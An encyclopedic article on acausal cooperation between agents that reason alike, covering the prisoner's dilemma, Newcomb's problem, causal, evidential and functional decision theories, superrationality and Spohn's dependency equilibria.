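# Acausal cooperation between AI agents and the stability of the equilibria it needs

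## The prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each cooperates because it recognizes that the other reasons in much the same way and so has probably reached the same conclusion. The idea comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose, and from a long philosophical dispute over what makes a choice rational. The clearest case is two copies of a deterministic computer program, which produce the same output from the same input however far apart they run. Whether this link between their decisions gives either copy a reason to cooperate is controversial. A further and probably harder question is whether the cooperation would survive once the agents understood themselves and each other better.

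### The game and the case for defection

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The usual story has two prisoners deciding whether to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version about trade that shows the structure better. Bill and Rose each own a cap, and each would prefer the other's. Suppose that each values its own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, and would happily have both. Without any contact, each must either give its cap away (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

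| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's payoff is therefore 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. Defecting adds 1 whatever the other does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. To follow this argument, a player needs to know only its own payoffs, not whether the other is rational. Yet two players who follow it get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

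Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of acts from which no player could gain by deviating, given that the other players stick to their part. Mutual cooperation fails this test because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. The condition that the others stick to their part is important here because it means a deviation changes one player's act and leaves the others' acts fixed. Even a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players, tests deviations this way.

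Suppose both players are copies of one deterministic program, running on separate machines with identical inputs, and each copy tries to maximize only its own payoff. The copies must make the same choice, so two of the four cells in the table can no longer occur. Either both cooperate and get 2, or both defect and get 1, so cooperating seems an easy choice for a copy that knows this. On this view, the dominance argument is wrong to compare 2 with 3, because no run of the program could produce the 3.

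A defender of dominance will reply that the payoff table hasn't changed. This copy cannot affect whether the other cooperates or defects, and an onlooker who could see the other's output would advise this copy to defect in either case. The copies will in fact make the same choice, but this gives neither any power over the other. The two sides agree on all the facts but disagree about what a player should hold fixed when it asks what would happen if it acted otherwise.

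### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

Philosophers know this disagreement from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand.

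Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. He argued that the prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come before the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could have supported one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and watching what it does. The most readily available replica is usually another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. In the running example, the partner's cooperation (worth 2) corresponds to the million, and the gain from defecting (worth 1) to the thousand.

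The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who dispute the identity. One reason for doubt is that a player who is certain of matching its partner no longer regards all four outcomes as possible, so it may not be facing a prisoner's dilemma. But this objection is strongest when the player is certain, and Lewis needed nothing close to certainty, as his threshold below shows.

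The two answers to Newcomb's problem correspond to two general theories of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. Both weigh the value of each outcome by a probability, and they part over which probability to use:

EDT: V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × value(act and state)

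CDT: U(act) = Σ P(state would obtain if the agent did the act) × value(act and state)

For players in isolation, the causal probability that the other cooperates is the same number, q, whichever act the player considers. CDT therefore values cooperation at 2q and defection at 2q + 1, and favours defection by exactly 1 at every q. It makes no difference if the player is certain that its partner is a twin. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a psychological twin is "auspicious but not efficacious": it is a good sign about the twin, but does nothing to the twin. EDT counts the sign. (Functional decision theory, a later proposal, reaches cooperation between copies by having each choose as if it set the output of their shared procedure.)

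The commonest complaint against CDT is that its followers end up poorer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent might do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand even though taking one box remains the wrong act when the time comes. I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶e̶ ̶c̶a̶s̶e̶

 of the twins this answer loses some of its force, since nobody there hands out prizes for character. A causal decision theorist can still call a cooperative twin a piece of luck that the player did nothing to bring about.

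Philosophers are split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports 73% for two boxes and 21% for one among 48 decision theorists. The survey did not ask about the prisoner's dilemma between twins, and a philosopher who rejects Lewis's identification of the two puzzles could answer them differently. Even so, most specialists appear to reject the kind of reasoning that acausal cooperation needs. Lewis also rejected it, holding that a prisoner should defect however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike.

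### Superrationality

The best-known argument for cooperating comes from Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*. He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do in a symmetric game, all ideal reasoners will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either everyone then cooperates or everyone defects, and each player prefers that everyone cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way, assume the others do too, and assume the others make the same assumption.

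He denied that this involves any strange causation. A pupil who first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 changes her estimate of what is in her classmates' sealed envelopes, not the answers themselves. Randomising does not help superrational players either. If both cooperate with probability x in the running example, each expects a payoff of 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is highest when x is 1.

The argument requires both that all superrational players choose alike and that each player decides by comparing the two matched outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Causal decision theory (CDT) rejects the second assumption, so two causal decision theorists with the same payoffs both defect, even though they also choose alike.

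Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent in a single move, which counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3, mutual defection paid both $1, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 apiece, while six cooperated and earned $15 apiece. Some of the cooperators had reasons quite unlike Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector.

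The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh, who noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly guessed that six or seven of the twenty players would cooperate. He then defected, because defecting against that many cooperators paid about three times as much as cooperating. Buresh used his similarity to the other players to predict their choices, but treated those choices as independent of his own.

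Hofstadter also noticed that such a link can transmit doubt. In a game that he credited to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty isolated people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who didn't push get nothing. Not pushing is a Nash equilibrium when everyone does it, so the players have a far easier task than in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet a player who wavers slightly, and takes this as a sign that everyone is wavering, has reason to waver more. Pushing is the better bet if each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing.

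### How strong the link must be

For an agent that does count its own choice as evidence, the running example yields an exact condition. Let *a* be the probability that the other cooperates if the player cooperates, and *b* the probability that the other cooperates if the player defects. Then:

V(cooperate) = 2a

V(defect) = 2b + 1

Cooperation has the higher value when 2a > 2b + 1, that is, when a − b > 1/2. The conditional difference, a − b, is how much more likely the player thinks the other is to cooperate when the player supposes that it will itself cooperate rather than defect. CDT in effect sets this difference to zero for isolated players.

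"Similar" often means that the two actions match with some probability p whatever the player does. Then a = p and b = 1 − p, so the conditional difference is 2p − 1. Cooperation has the higher conditional expected payoff when p exceeds 3/4. Lewis derived an equivalent condition. He averaged the player's confidence in a match given each of the two acts, and showed that the theories disagree once this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With his dollar figures the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The running example is fairly demanding, with r = 1/2 and a threshold of 3/4. Modest similarity is enough when the player gives up little by cooperating compared with what it gains if the other agent cooperates.

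Whether cooperation is the better choice depends on the difference between a and b, not on the partner's general willingness to cooperate. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, the partner is likely to cooperate, but the difference is only 0.4, and defection has the higher expected payoff, 2.0 against 1.8. With a much less generous partner, for whom a is 0.6 and b is 0.05, cooperation has the higher expected payoff, 1.2 against 1.1. A record of matching choices can also mislead. Two agents that each independently cooperate 95% of the time will match in about 90% of games, even though the difference between a and b is zero.

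With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3a > 1 + 4b, where a is the probability that the other agent cooperates if the first cooperates, and b is the probability that it cooperates if the first defects. The difference a − b must therefore exceed 1/3 when b is 0 and 1/2 when b is 1/2. A single threshold would work for every b only if defecting gained an agent the same amount whatever the other agent did.

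### What acausal cooperation assumes

This kind of cooperation requires each player to believe in a large enough conditional difference and to use a decision theory that gives that difference weight. The players don't need to care about each other, move at the same time or be exact copies. Each player forms its own belief about the difference, and one that overestimates it may cooperate while the other defects, and get 0.

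Repetition supports cooperation through a different mechanism, although the arithmetic is similar. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood and Dresher's work, described the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, and noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. In the running example, this requires the chance of another round to always be at least 1/2. The player again gives up 1 for a sufficient chance of 2, but now its cooperation causes the benefit, because the partner sees the move and responds to it. Reputation extends the same mechanism to future partners who hear about the move. Contracts change the payoffs directly. A fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation the dominant act, which is roughly how Thomas Hobbes justified the state. A causal decision theorist can endorse all of these. Acausal cooperation is meant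 for the single game with no observers and no enforcement, where the conditional difference is the only reason to cooperate.

The 1/2 rule takes that difference as given. Shared code would produce it, and so perhaps would a looser resemblance, such as one reported to both agents as a similarity score. But a conditional probability is usually defined as a ratio, which has no value when the agent gives zero probability to the act it conditions on. An agent that already knows it will cooperate may therefore have no definite belief about what its partner would do if the agent defected. This leaves open where a conditional difference above 1/2 comes from, and whether it lasts once the agents know their own plans and can gain from merely looking similar.

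## Choosing the output of a shared decision procedure

One possible source of a large conditional difference is a computation that both agents run. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory all build on this idea. They grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a website where AI researchers and hobbyists debate rationality. An agent that follows one of these theories asks what would happen if the computation behind its choice had a different result everywhere it runs, rather than what would happen if its body moved differently.

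### From timeless to functional decision theory

Nozick had challenged people who take one box in Newcomb's problem to explain how it differs from cases where an act is only a symptom of something bad. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, responded with a hypothetical gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of chewing gum. Chewing gum slightly lowers the risk of dying from an abscess, from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among non-carriers. But it is also evidence that one carries the gene, much as taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

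Yudkowsky distinguished the cases by asking what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. It would commit to taking one box, because the predictor would detect the commitment and put in the million. It would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since this would not change its genes. He attributed the difference to the fact that the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice come from correlated computations, while the gene does not run a computation. Timeless decision theory therefore adds the output of the agent's computation to a causal diagram and draws arrows from it to every process that runs the computation. The agent chooses as though it controlled that output. In a prisoner's dilemma between agents that reason alike, both moves depend on the same output, and Yudkowsky presented the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

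Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described the agent as a program S that knows its own source code, receives an input X and must return an output Y. Any program that calls S on X receives Y. The choice also has logical consequences for programs that never call S but contain an equivalent routine, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. The agent picks the output with the best expected consequences across all the programs it cares about, including the one that describes the physical universe. It judges what depends on its output using a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai assumed but did not construct.

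Dai's larger departure was that S never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it observes, which is why the theory later became known as updateless. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Seen from before the toss, though, a habit of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so Dai's agent pays. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, followers of CDT and EDT would both agree to this beforehand and refuse when the time came. A later version of the theory chooses a whole policy f, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives its value as:

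EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the programs the agent cares about, U(E) is how much the agent values E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, if the agent adopts f.

Functional decision theory (FDT) restates these ideas in a form close to CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) bases it on a relation called subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. The systems needn't share a history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't subjunctively depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would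 leave the one in Tokyo pink.

The FDT rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for its observations and V for its payoff. G is a graph of what depends on what, including mathematical facts as well as physical events. The *do* operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. CDT applies it to the physical act, so a CDT agent imagines its own move changing while its twin's stays fixed. An FDT agent imagines the function returning a different answer wherever it runs, and it can do this without believing that a signal passes between it and its twin.

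### Full and partial copies

In the running example, two exact copies compute the same function, F. The partner cooperates with probability 1 if F returns "cooperate" and with probability 0 if F returns "defect". The conditional difference is therefore 1, and FDT recommends cooperation.

EDT gives the same figures for copies, but it calculates them by conditioning on the act, which requires the agent to give both acts nonzero probability. FDT sets F's output directly, so an agent that is certain it will cooperate can still compare cooperating with defecting. However, its off-path belief about what the partner would do if it defected is only as accurate as its graph.

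Dai's routine that agrees with S on only some inputs suggests a case of partial sharing. Suppose the player thinks that its partner computes F in this game with probability s, and otherwise runs something unrelated that cooperates with probability q. Then:

a = s + (1 − s)q

b = (1 − s)q

The conditional difference equals s, and cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting when s is above 1/2, regardless of q. For example, if s is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the expected payoff is 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

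It is harder to say what FDT recommends when two programs are known to share a part. Suppose both call the same module and normally do what it returns, but the player's program then runs a private check that could turn cooperation into defection. In fact, the module returns "cooperate" and the check passes. What the partner would have done if the player had defected depends on what the player counts as its decision procedure. If it counts the module, a different output there changes both moves, and the difference is 1. If it counts the whole program, including the check, then changing the program's output doesn't affect the module, which runs earlier, so the partner still cooperates and the difference is 0. Neither the formula nor the percentage of shared code determines which to use. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept that a full specification of FDT will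 require a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

### Correlation without a shared function

An EDT agent refuses the gum because it treats chewing as strong evidence that it carries the gene. An FDT agent chews, because its graph has no arrow from its decision function to its genes. Evidential theorists reply with the well-known tickle defence, which holds that an agent that has noticed its own craving for gum already has the evidence that it carries the gene, and chewing adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this defence works for a nearly identical problem about smoking, which they call "badly confused" and would like philosophers to abandon.

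They rely instead on a case where self-knowledge doesn't help. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. It then sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is clean and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. Once the owner has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is clean, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, since its policy affects when such letters arrive but not whether the house has termites.

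The same disagreement can arise in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players come from a town where people's choices match 90% of the time, but not because they share a decision procedure. An EDT agent that treats 90% as the probability that the other player's choice will match its own cooperates, because it expects a payoff of 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. An FDT agent defects because the similarity doesn't come from a shared decision procedure. FDT therefore supports acausal cooperation in fewer cases than EDT does.

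In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) treated this as a defect. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and run nothing like the agent's algorithm. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as it would in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could simply accept this result. MacAskill replied that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

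### Whether two systems run the same function

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which systems run an agent's function. He argues that what a physical process computes depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and that nothing in the process makes one interpretation correct. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means there what it means here, but it computes the same sums as an ordinary calculator if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. If he is right, FDT's advice about predictors and twins depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

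A defender of FDT can accept that interpretations vary but deny that this matters. One calculator's display determines the other's, however one reads the minus sign. A twin whose program writes 0 for cooperation where the player's writes 1 still gives away its cap in the same circumstances, and the payoffs depend on caps. But this reply only requires that one output can be inferred from the other, not that both processes compute the same function, and a mere correlation also allows that inference. FDT needs a stricter relation to exclude the gum gene. MacAskill thinks the best reply would be a theory of when two processes run the same algorithm, but he points out that most existing theories let a single process run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to run the same algorithm as the agent, who would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its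 choice.

The objection seems weak for two copies of one program on identical machines, since any sensible interpretation of one machine also applies to the other. It is much stronger for agents that different people built in different ways.

MacAskill adds that one could turn a gene into a predictor through a series of tiny changes, and that FDT's advice would have to flip at one of them. This is less troubling if dependence comes in degrees, as s did above. The value of cooperating then rises smoothly and overtakes that of defecting at s = 1/2, and every theory that maximizes expected value has switching points like this. Someone would still have to say how to measure the degree of dependence. Demski replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because FDT was an umbrella term for several theories, and that other decision theories seem to face the same indeterminacy.

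### Supposing that a function had a different output

If F returns "cooperate", it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. An agent that asks what would follow if F returned "defect" is then supposing something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* divides the resulting objection to FDT into two premises: FDT requires agents to assign probabilities to counterpossibles, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do so.

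*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) describes problems that could arise from supposing that F returns an output it doesn't. In ordinary mathematics a falsehood implies everything, so falsely supposing that F returns "defect" implies both that the twin defects and that it cooperates. An agent that tries to avoid this by keeping its belief in basic arithmetic may break the laws of probability, since the arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether F would still give its usual answers to other problems under the supposition.

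Yudkowsky and Soares call the missing account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. This comparison is limited because the mathematician doesn't know which side is impossible, whereas an agent that has worked out that F returns "cooperate" knows that any other output is impossible.

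Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks FDT can survive the objection because it doesn't always need counterpossibles. An agent can take "my decision procedure" to mean whatever procedure it might have had, and it could have had a different one. This reading suits people, since few of them know exactly what procedure they follow. It doesn't suit an agent that is certain of its own code, and such artificial agents were the original reason for developing FDT. Twins are a further complication, because a difference in one twin's program would extend to the other's if it came from the template both were copied from, but not if someone had altered one copy afterwards.

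Kocurek disputes the other premise by listing several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some use impossible worlds, and others put mathematical facts into causal models. He favours treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, which lets the agent's probabilities obey the usual laws. He concedes that context determines which changes of meaning are reasonable, so two careful agents could reach different conditional differences. There is also no method yet for discovering subjunctive dependence by observation and experiment, as there is for causes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

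### Profitable dispositions and rational acts

These repairs don't matter to a causal decision theorist. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) states CDT in terms of dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. The agent weights an act's value under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis. An isolated player in the running example has only two hypotheses to consider: the other player cooperates whatever I do, or the other player defects whatever I do. Learning that the other player is a twin may change the probabilities of these hypotheses. It doesn't add a third in which the twin's move depends on the player's, because the player knows it can't influence the twin's move, so defection keeps its advantage.

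Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument assumes its conclusion by varying one agent's act while holding its twin's fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. FDT's own version of dominance instead holds fixed the dependence between the two acts, and by that standard defecting against a copy is dominated. Since each theory does well by its own standard, they prefer to compare theories by their results. They argue that FDT agents end up better off, and that a theory of rational choice should benefit the people who follow it.

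Schwarz disputes both claims. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the victim refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that for someone already facing the demand, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Among people in that position, those who pay do better. He grants that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses, but argues that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it produces are mistakes.

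Schwarz also argues that FDT agents do not always do best over a lifetime. He imagines someone who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, his father would probably have had none and he would not exist. He therefore follows FDT, has children and is miserable. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, but they have no formal definition of fairness that would settle such cases.

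In MacAskill's starker example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in Left because it expected the agent to take Right. FDT recommends Left, since an agent whose procedure returns "Left" almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. Demski defends this by judging the policy from before the prediction, when the chance of burning was negligible. MacAskill judges the act by what the agent now knows, and finds taking Left absurd. He would assess acts and character separately, so defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right kind of person to be, for instance if others can tell who is a cooperator.

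In the twin case, the disagreement is partly about timing. A causal decision theorist who writes a program before someone copies it will make it cooperate, because this causes both copies to cooperate and each gets 2. After the copying, a CDT agent in either machine would calculate that defecting gains it 1. Yudkowsky and Soares think it damning that, by CDT's own standards, its followers should adopt a different theory for future problems. Some causal decision theorists accept this as a fact about rational agents in awkward circumstances. Under CDT, cooperation can therefore be rational if someone arranged it in advance, but not if the agents merely discover that they are alike.

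Schwarz's own proposal is to make agents cooperate by changing what they want. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A CDT agent that values the other's payoff more than half as much as its own will therefore cooperate whatever the other does. The threshold of 1/2 is the same as for the conditional difference, but a selfish FDT agent cooperates only where it believes the dependence is strong enough, while the caring agent cooperates even with a stranger who is certain to defect.

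### When the other agent is predicting too

When two different FDT agents play a game, each needs a graph showing how the other's output depends on its own before it can choose, but the other's output depends on a graph of the same kind. This circularity doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, which specifies how the predictor responds, or in a game against an exact copy, whose output the agent doesn't need to predict separately.

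If each agent believes the other would match its move, cooperating looks worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate. If each believes the other will defect regardless, cooperating looks worth 0 and defecting 1, so both defect. Both pairs of beliefs are consistent with the resulting play, because neither agent sees what the other would have done after a different output. The FDT formula takes the graph as given, so it works with either pair. Agents that could read each other's code might check some of these beliefs, but they would be playing a different game.

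A commenter on Dai's post raised a version of this problem. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would themselves defect, it seems that each should program their AI to defect, even if this means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. So even if both programs are called "updateless", whether they cooperate depends on how the designers' choices are linked.

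Choosing whole policies doesn't remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version of FDT that does this and note that it matters in some problems with several agents, but they set those problems aside. Demski says that updateless theory has a clear standard of success for a single player, the highest expected value by the agent's own prior beliefs, but that this standard doesn't cover games with several players. A theory for such games would have to specify which sets of beliefs about each other the agents can jointly hold and, if there is more than one, how the agents come to share one.

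## Equilibria with linked beliefs

Two agents that each treat their own choice as evidence about the other's need beliefs that fit together. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn formalized this fit as a dependency equilibrium, a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which every action played maximizes its player's expected payoff, conditional on performing it. Spohn had thought of the idea in 1982 but dismissed it because it seemed to require each player's choice to cause the other's. The 2003 paper includes a causal account meant to remove that difficulty.

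### What a player holds fixed

A joint distribution p gives a probability to each pair of actions. It also fixes the conditional probability p(t | s) that the other player does t if this player does s. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, begins with the following condition. For each player, for every action s that the player performs with positive probability, and for every alternative s′:

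Σ p(t | s) × u(s, t) ≥ Σ p(t | s′) × u(s′, t)

Here u is the player's payoff, and each sum runs over the other player's actions t. This is EDT applied to both players at once, with both drawing their beliefs from the same p. The probabilities describe what the players believe about each other, so neither player needs to randomize.

In a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are independent, so p(t | s) equals p(t | s′), and the condition reduces to the usual best-response requirement. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a dependency equilibrium.

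Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, allows linked choices too, but it treats deviations differently. A mediator draws a pair of actions from p and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying:

Σ p(t | s) × u(s, t) ≥ Σ p(t | s) × u(s′, t)

The two conditions differ by a single prime mark. A player who is told "s" but considers playing s′ still has the beliefs about the other player that came with being told "s", because disobeying the mediator doesn't change what the mediator told the other player.

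This kind of correlation can raise both players' payoffs. In Hawk and Dove, suppose two doves get 6 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 7 while the dove gets 2, and two hawks get nothing. The best equal payoff is about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a mediator cannot help. A player told to cooperate expects 2a from obeying and 2a + 1 from disobeying, where a is the probability that the other cooperates given that instruction. The mediator therefore never recommends cooperation in a correlated equilibrium, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

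### The prisoner's dilemma

A player who performs both actions with positive probability in a dependency equilibrium can't prefer either one. In the running example this means that the conditional difference, a − b, must be exactly 1/2, where b is again the probability that the other cooperates if the player defects. One distribution that satisfies this for both players is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
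|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Player defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

A cooperator meets a cooperator with probability 3/4, and a defector meets one with probability 1/4. Both actions are worth 1.5.

This is one member of a family. For any x between 0 and 1, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x:

P(both cooperate) = x(1 + x)/2

P(both defect) = (1 − x)(2 − x)/2

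P(each mismatch) = x(1 − x)/2

Each player expects a payoff of 1 + x, as Hofstadter's players would if they randomised independently. The link between the choices stops either player from preferring to defect, but it doesn't raise this payoff.

Some equilibria are also lopsided. In the most extreme one, both players cooperate, both defect, or Ann cooperates while Bob defects, each with probability 1/3. Ann's expected payoff is then 1 and Bob's is 2. Ann does no better than under mutual defection, but she has no reason to change, because if she defected, she would expect Bob to defect for certain, which is also worth 1 to her. A link between choices can therefore sustain one-sided exploitation as well as cooperation.

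### Beliefs about an action nobody takes

The first version of the condition doesn't apply if both players are certain to cooperate, since p(t | defect) then has no value. Spohn's official definition avoids this with a limit. A distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, … converges to it, where each gives every pair of actions a positive probability, and where, for every action s that has positive probability in p and every alternative s′:

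lim Σ pᵣ(t | s) × u(s, t) ≥ lim Σ pᵣ(t | s′) × u(s′, t)

To see that mutual cooperation passes, suppose mutual defection has a small probability ε, each mismatch has probability ε², and mutual cooperation has the remaining probability. As ε shrinks, the distribution approaches certain mutual cooperation. A player who defects meets a cooperator with probability ε²/(ε + ε²), which shrinks to zero. In the limit, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

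A different sequence gives the opposite result. Suppose each player defects by mistake with probability ε, independently of the other. A defector then almost always meets a cooperator, so defecting is worth 3 in the limit. Mutual cooperation still qualifies, because the definition requires only one sequence that works. In effect, it counts as an equilibrium because the players could hold an off-path belief that supports it, namely any b of 1/2 or less. The definition gives no reason to expect them to hold such a belief, and neither player will ever defect and find out whether it is true.

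*Dependency Equilibria*, a longer manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also offers a version without limits. This version uses Popper measures, which take conditional probabilities as basic and so can define them even given actions that have probability zero. They prove that the two versions pick out the same distributions. An agent certain of cooperating can therefore have a definite belief about what would happen if it defected, but the mathematics does not determine what that belief should be.

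### A causal basis for the link

Game theorists assume that players who move separately don't influence each other, and usually infer that their choices are statistically independent. Spohn and colleagues call this inference a fallacy. By Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, two correlated events may share a cause even though neither affects the other, as a falling barometer and a storm do. Two players can therefore reasonably believe that their choices are correlated without believing that either choice affects the other.

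Causal decision theorists could accept all this and still deny that the correlation is a reason to cooperate. Spohn tries to supply a reason with his reflexive decision theory. Ordinary decision models treat an action as if it had no causes, but his models add the agent's decision situation (the beliefs and desires that lead it to act) and allow this situation to have effects besides the action.

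In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight finds a firm intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes three hours of sickness and no lasting harm. By noon the scientist has either paid or not, so there is no longer any reason to drink, and a person who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. In Spohn's model, a decision made before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking. Spohn then removes the decision from the model and draws an arrow from the drinking to the scan, although the scan came first. The arrow represents their common cause, not backward causation. Drinking then has the higher conditional expected value, so a rational agent decides to drink, gets the money and drinks.

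Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent was in effect already committed to taking one box when the predictor examined it, the commitment caused both the prediction and the choice, and taking one box is rational. If some earlier factor caused both the prediction and the decision, he agrees with those who take both boxes. He thinks agents can often decide early, and do better if they do. On these grounds, his *Reversing 30 years of discussion* argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. A reply, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

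For the prisoner's dilemma, Spohn draws arrows in both directions between the players' decision situations to represent how they influence each other while the two decisions form. For example, two criminals who have long worked together might develop linked beliefs that persist after the police separate the pair.

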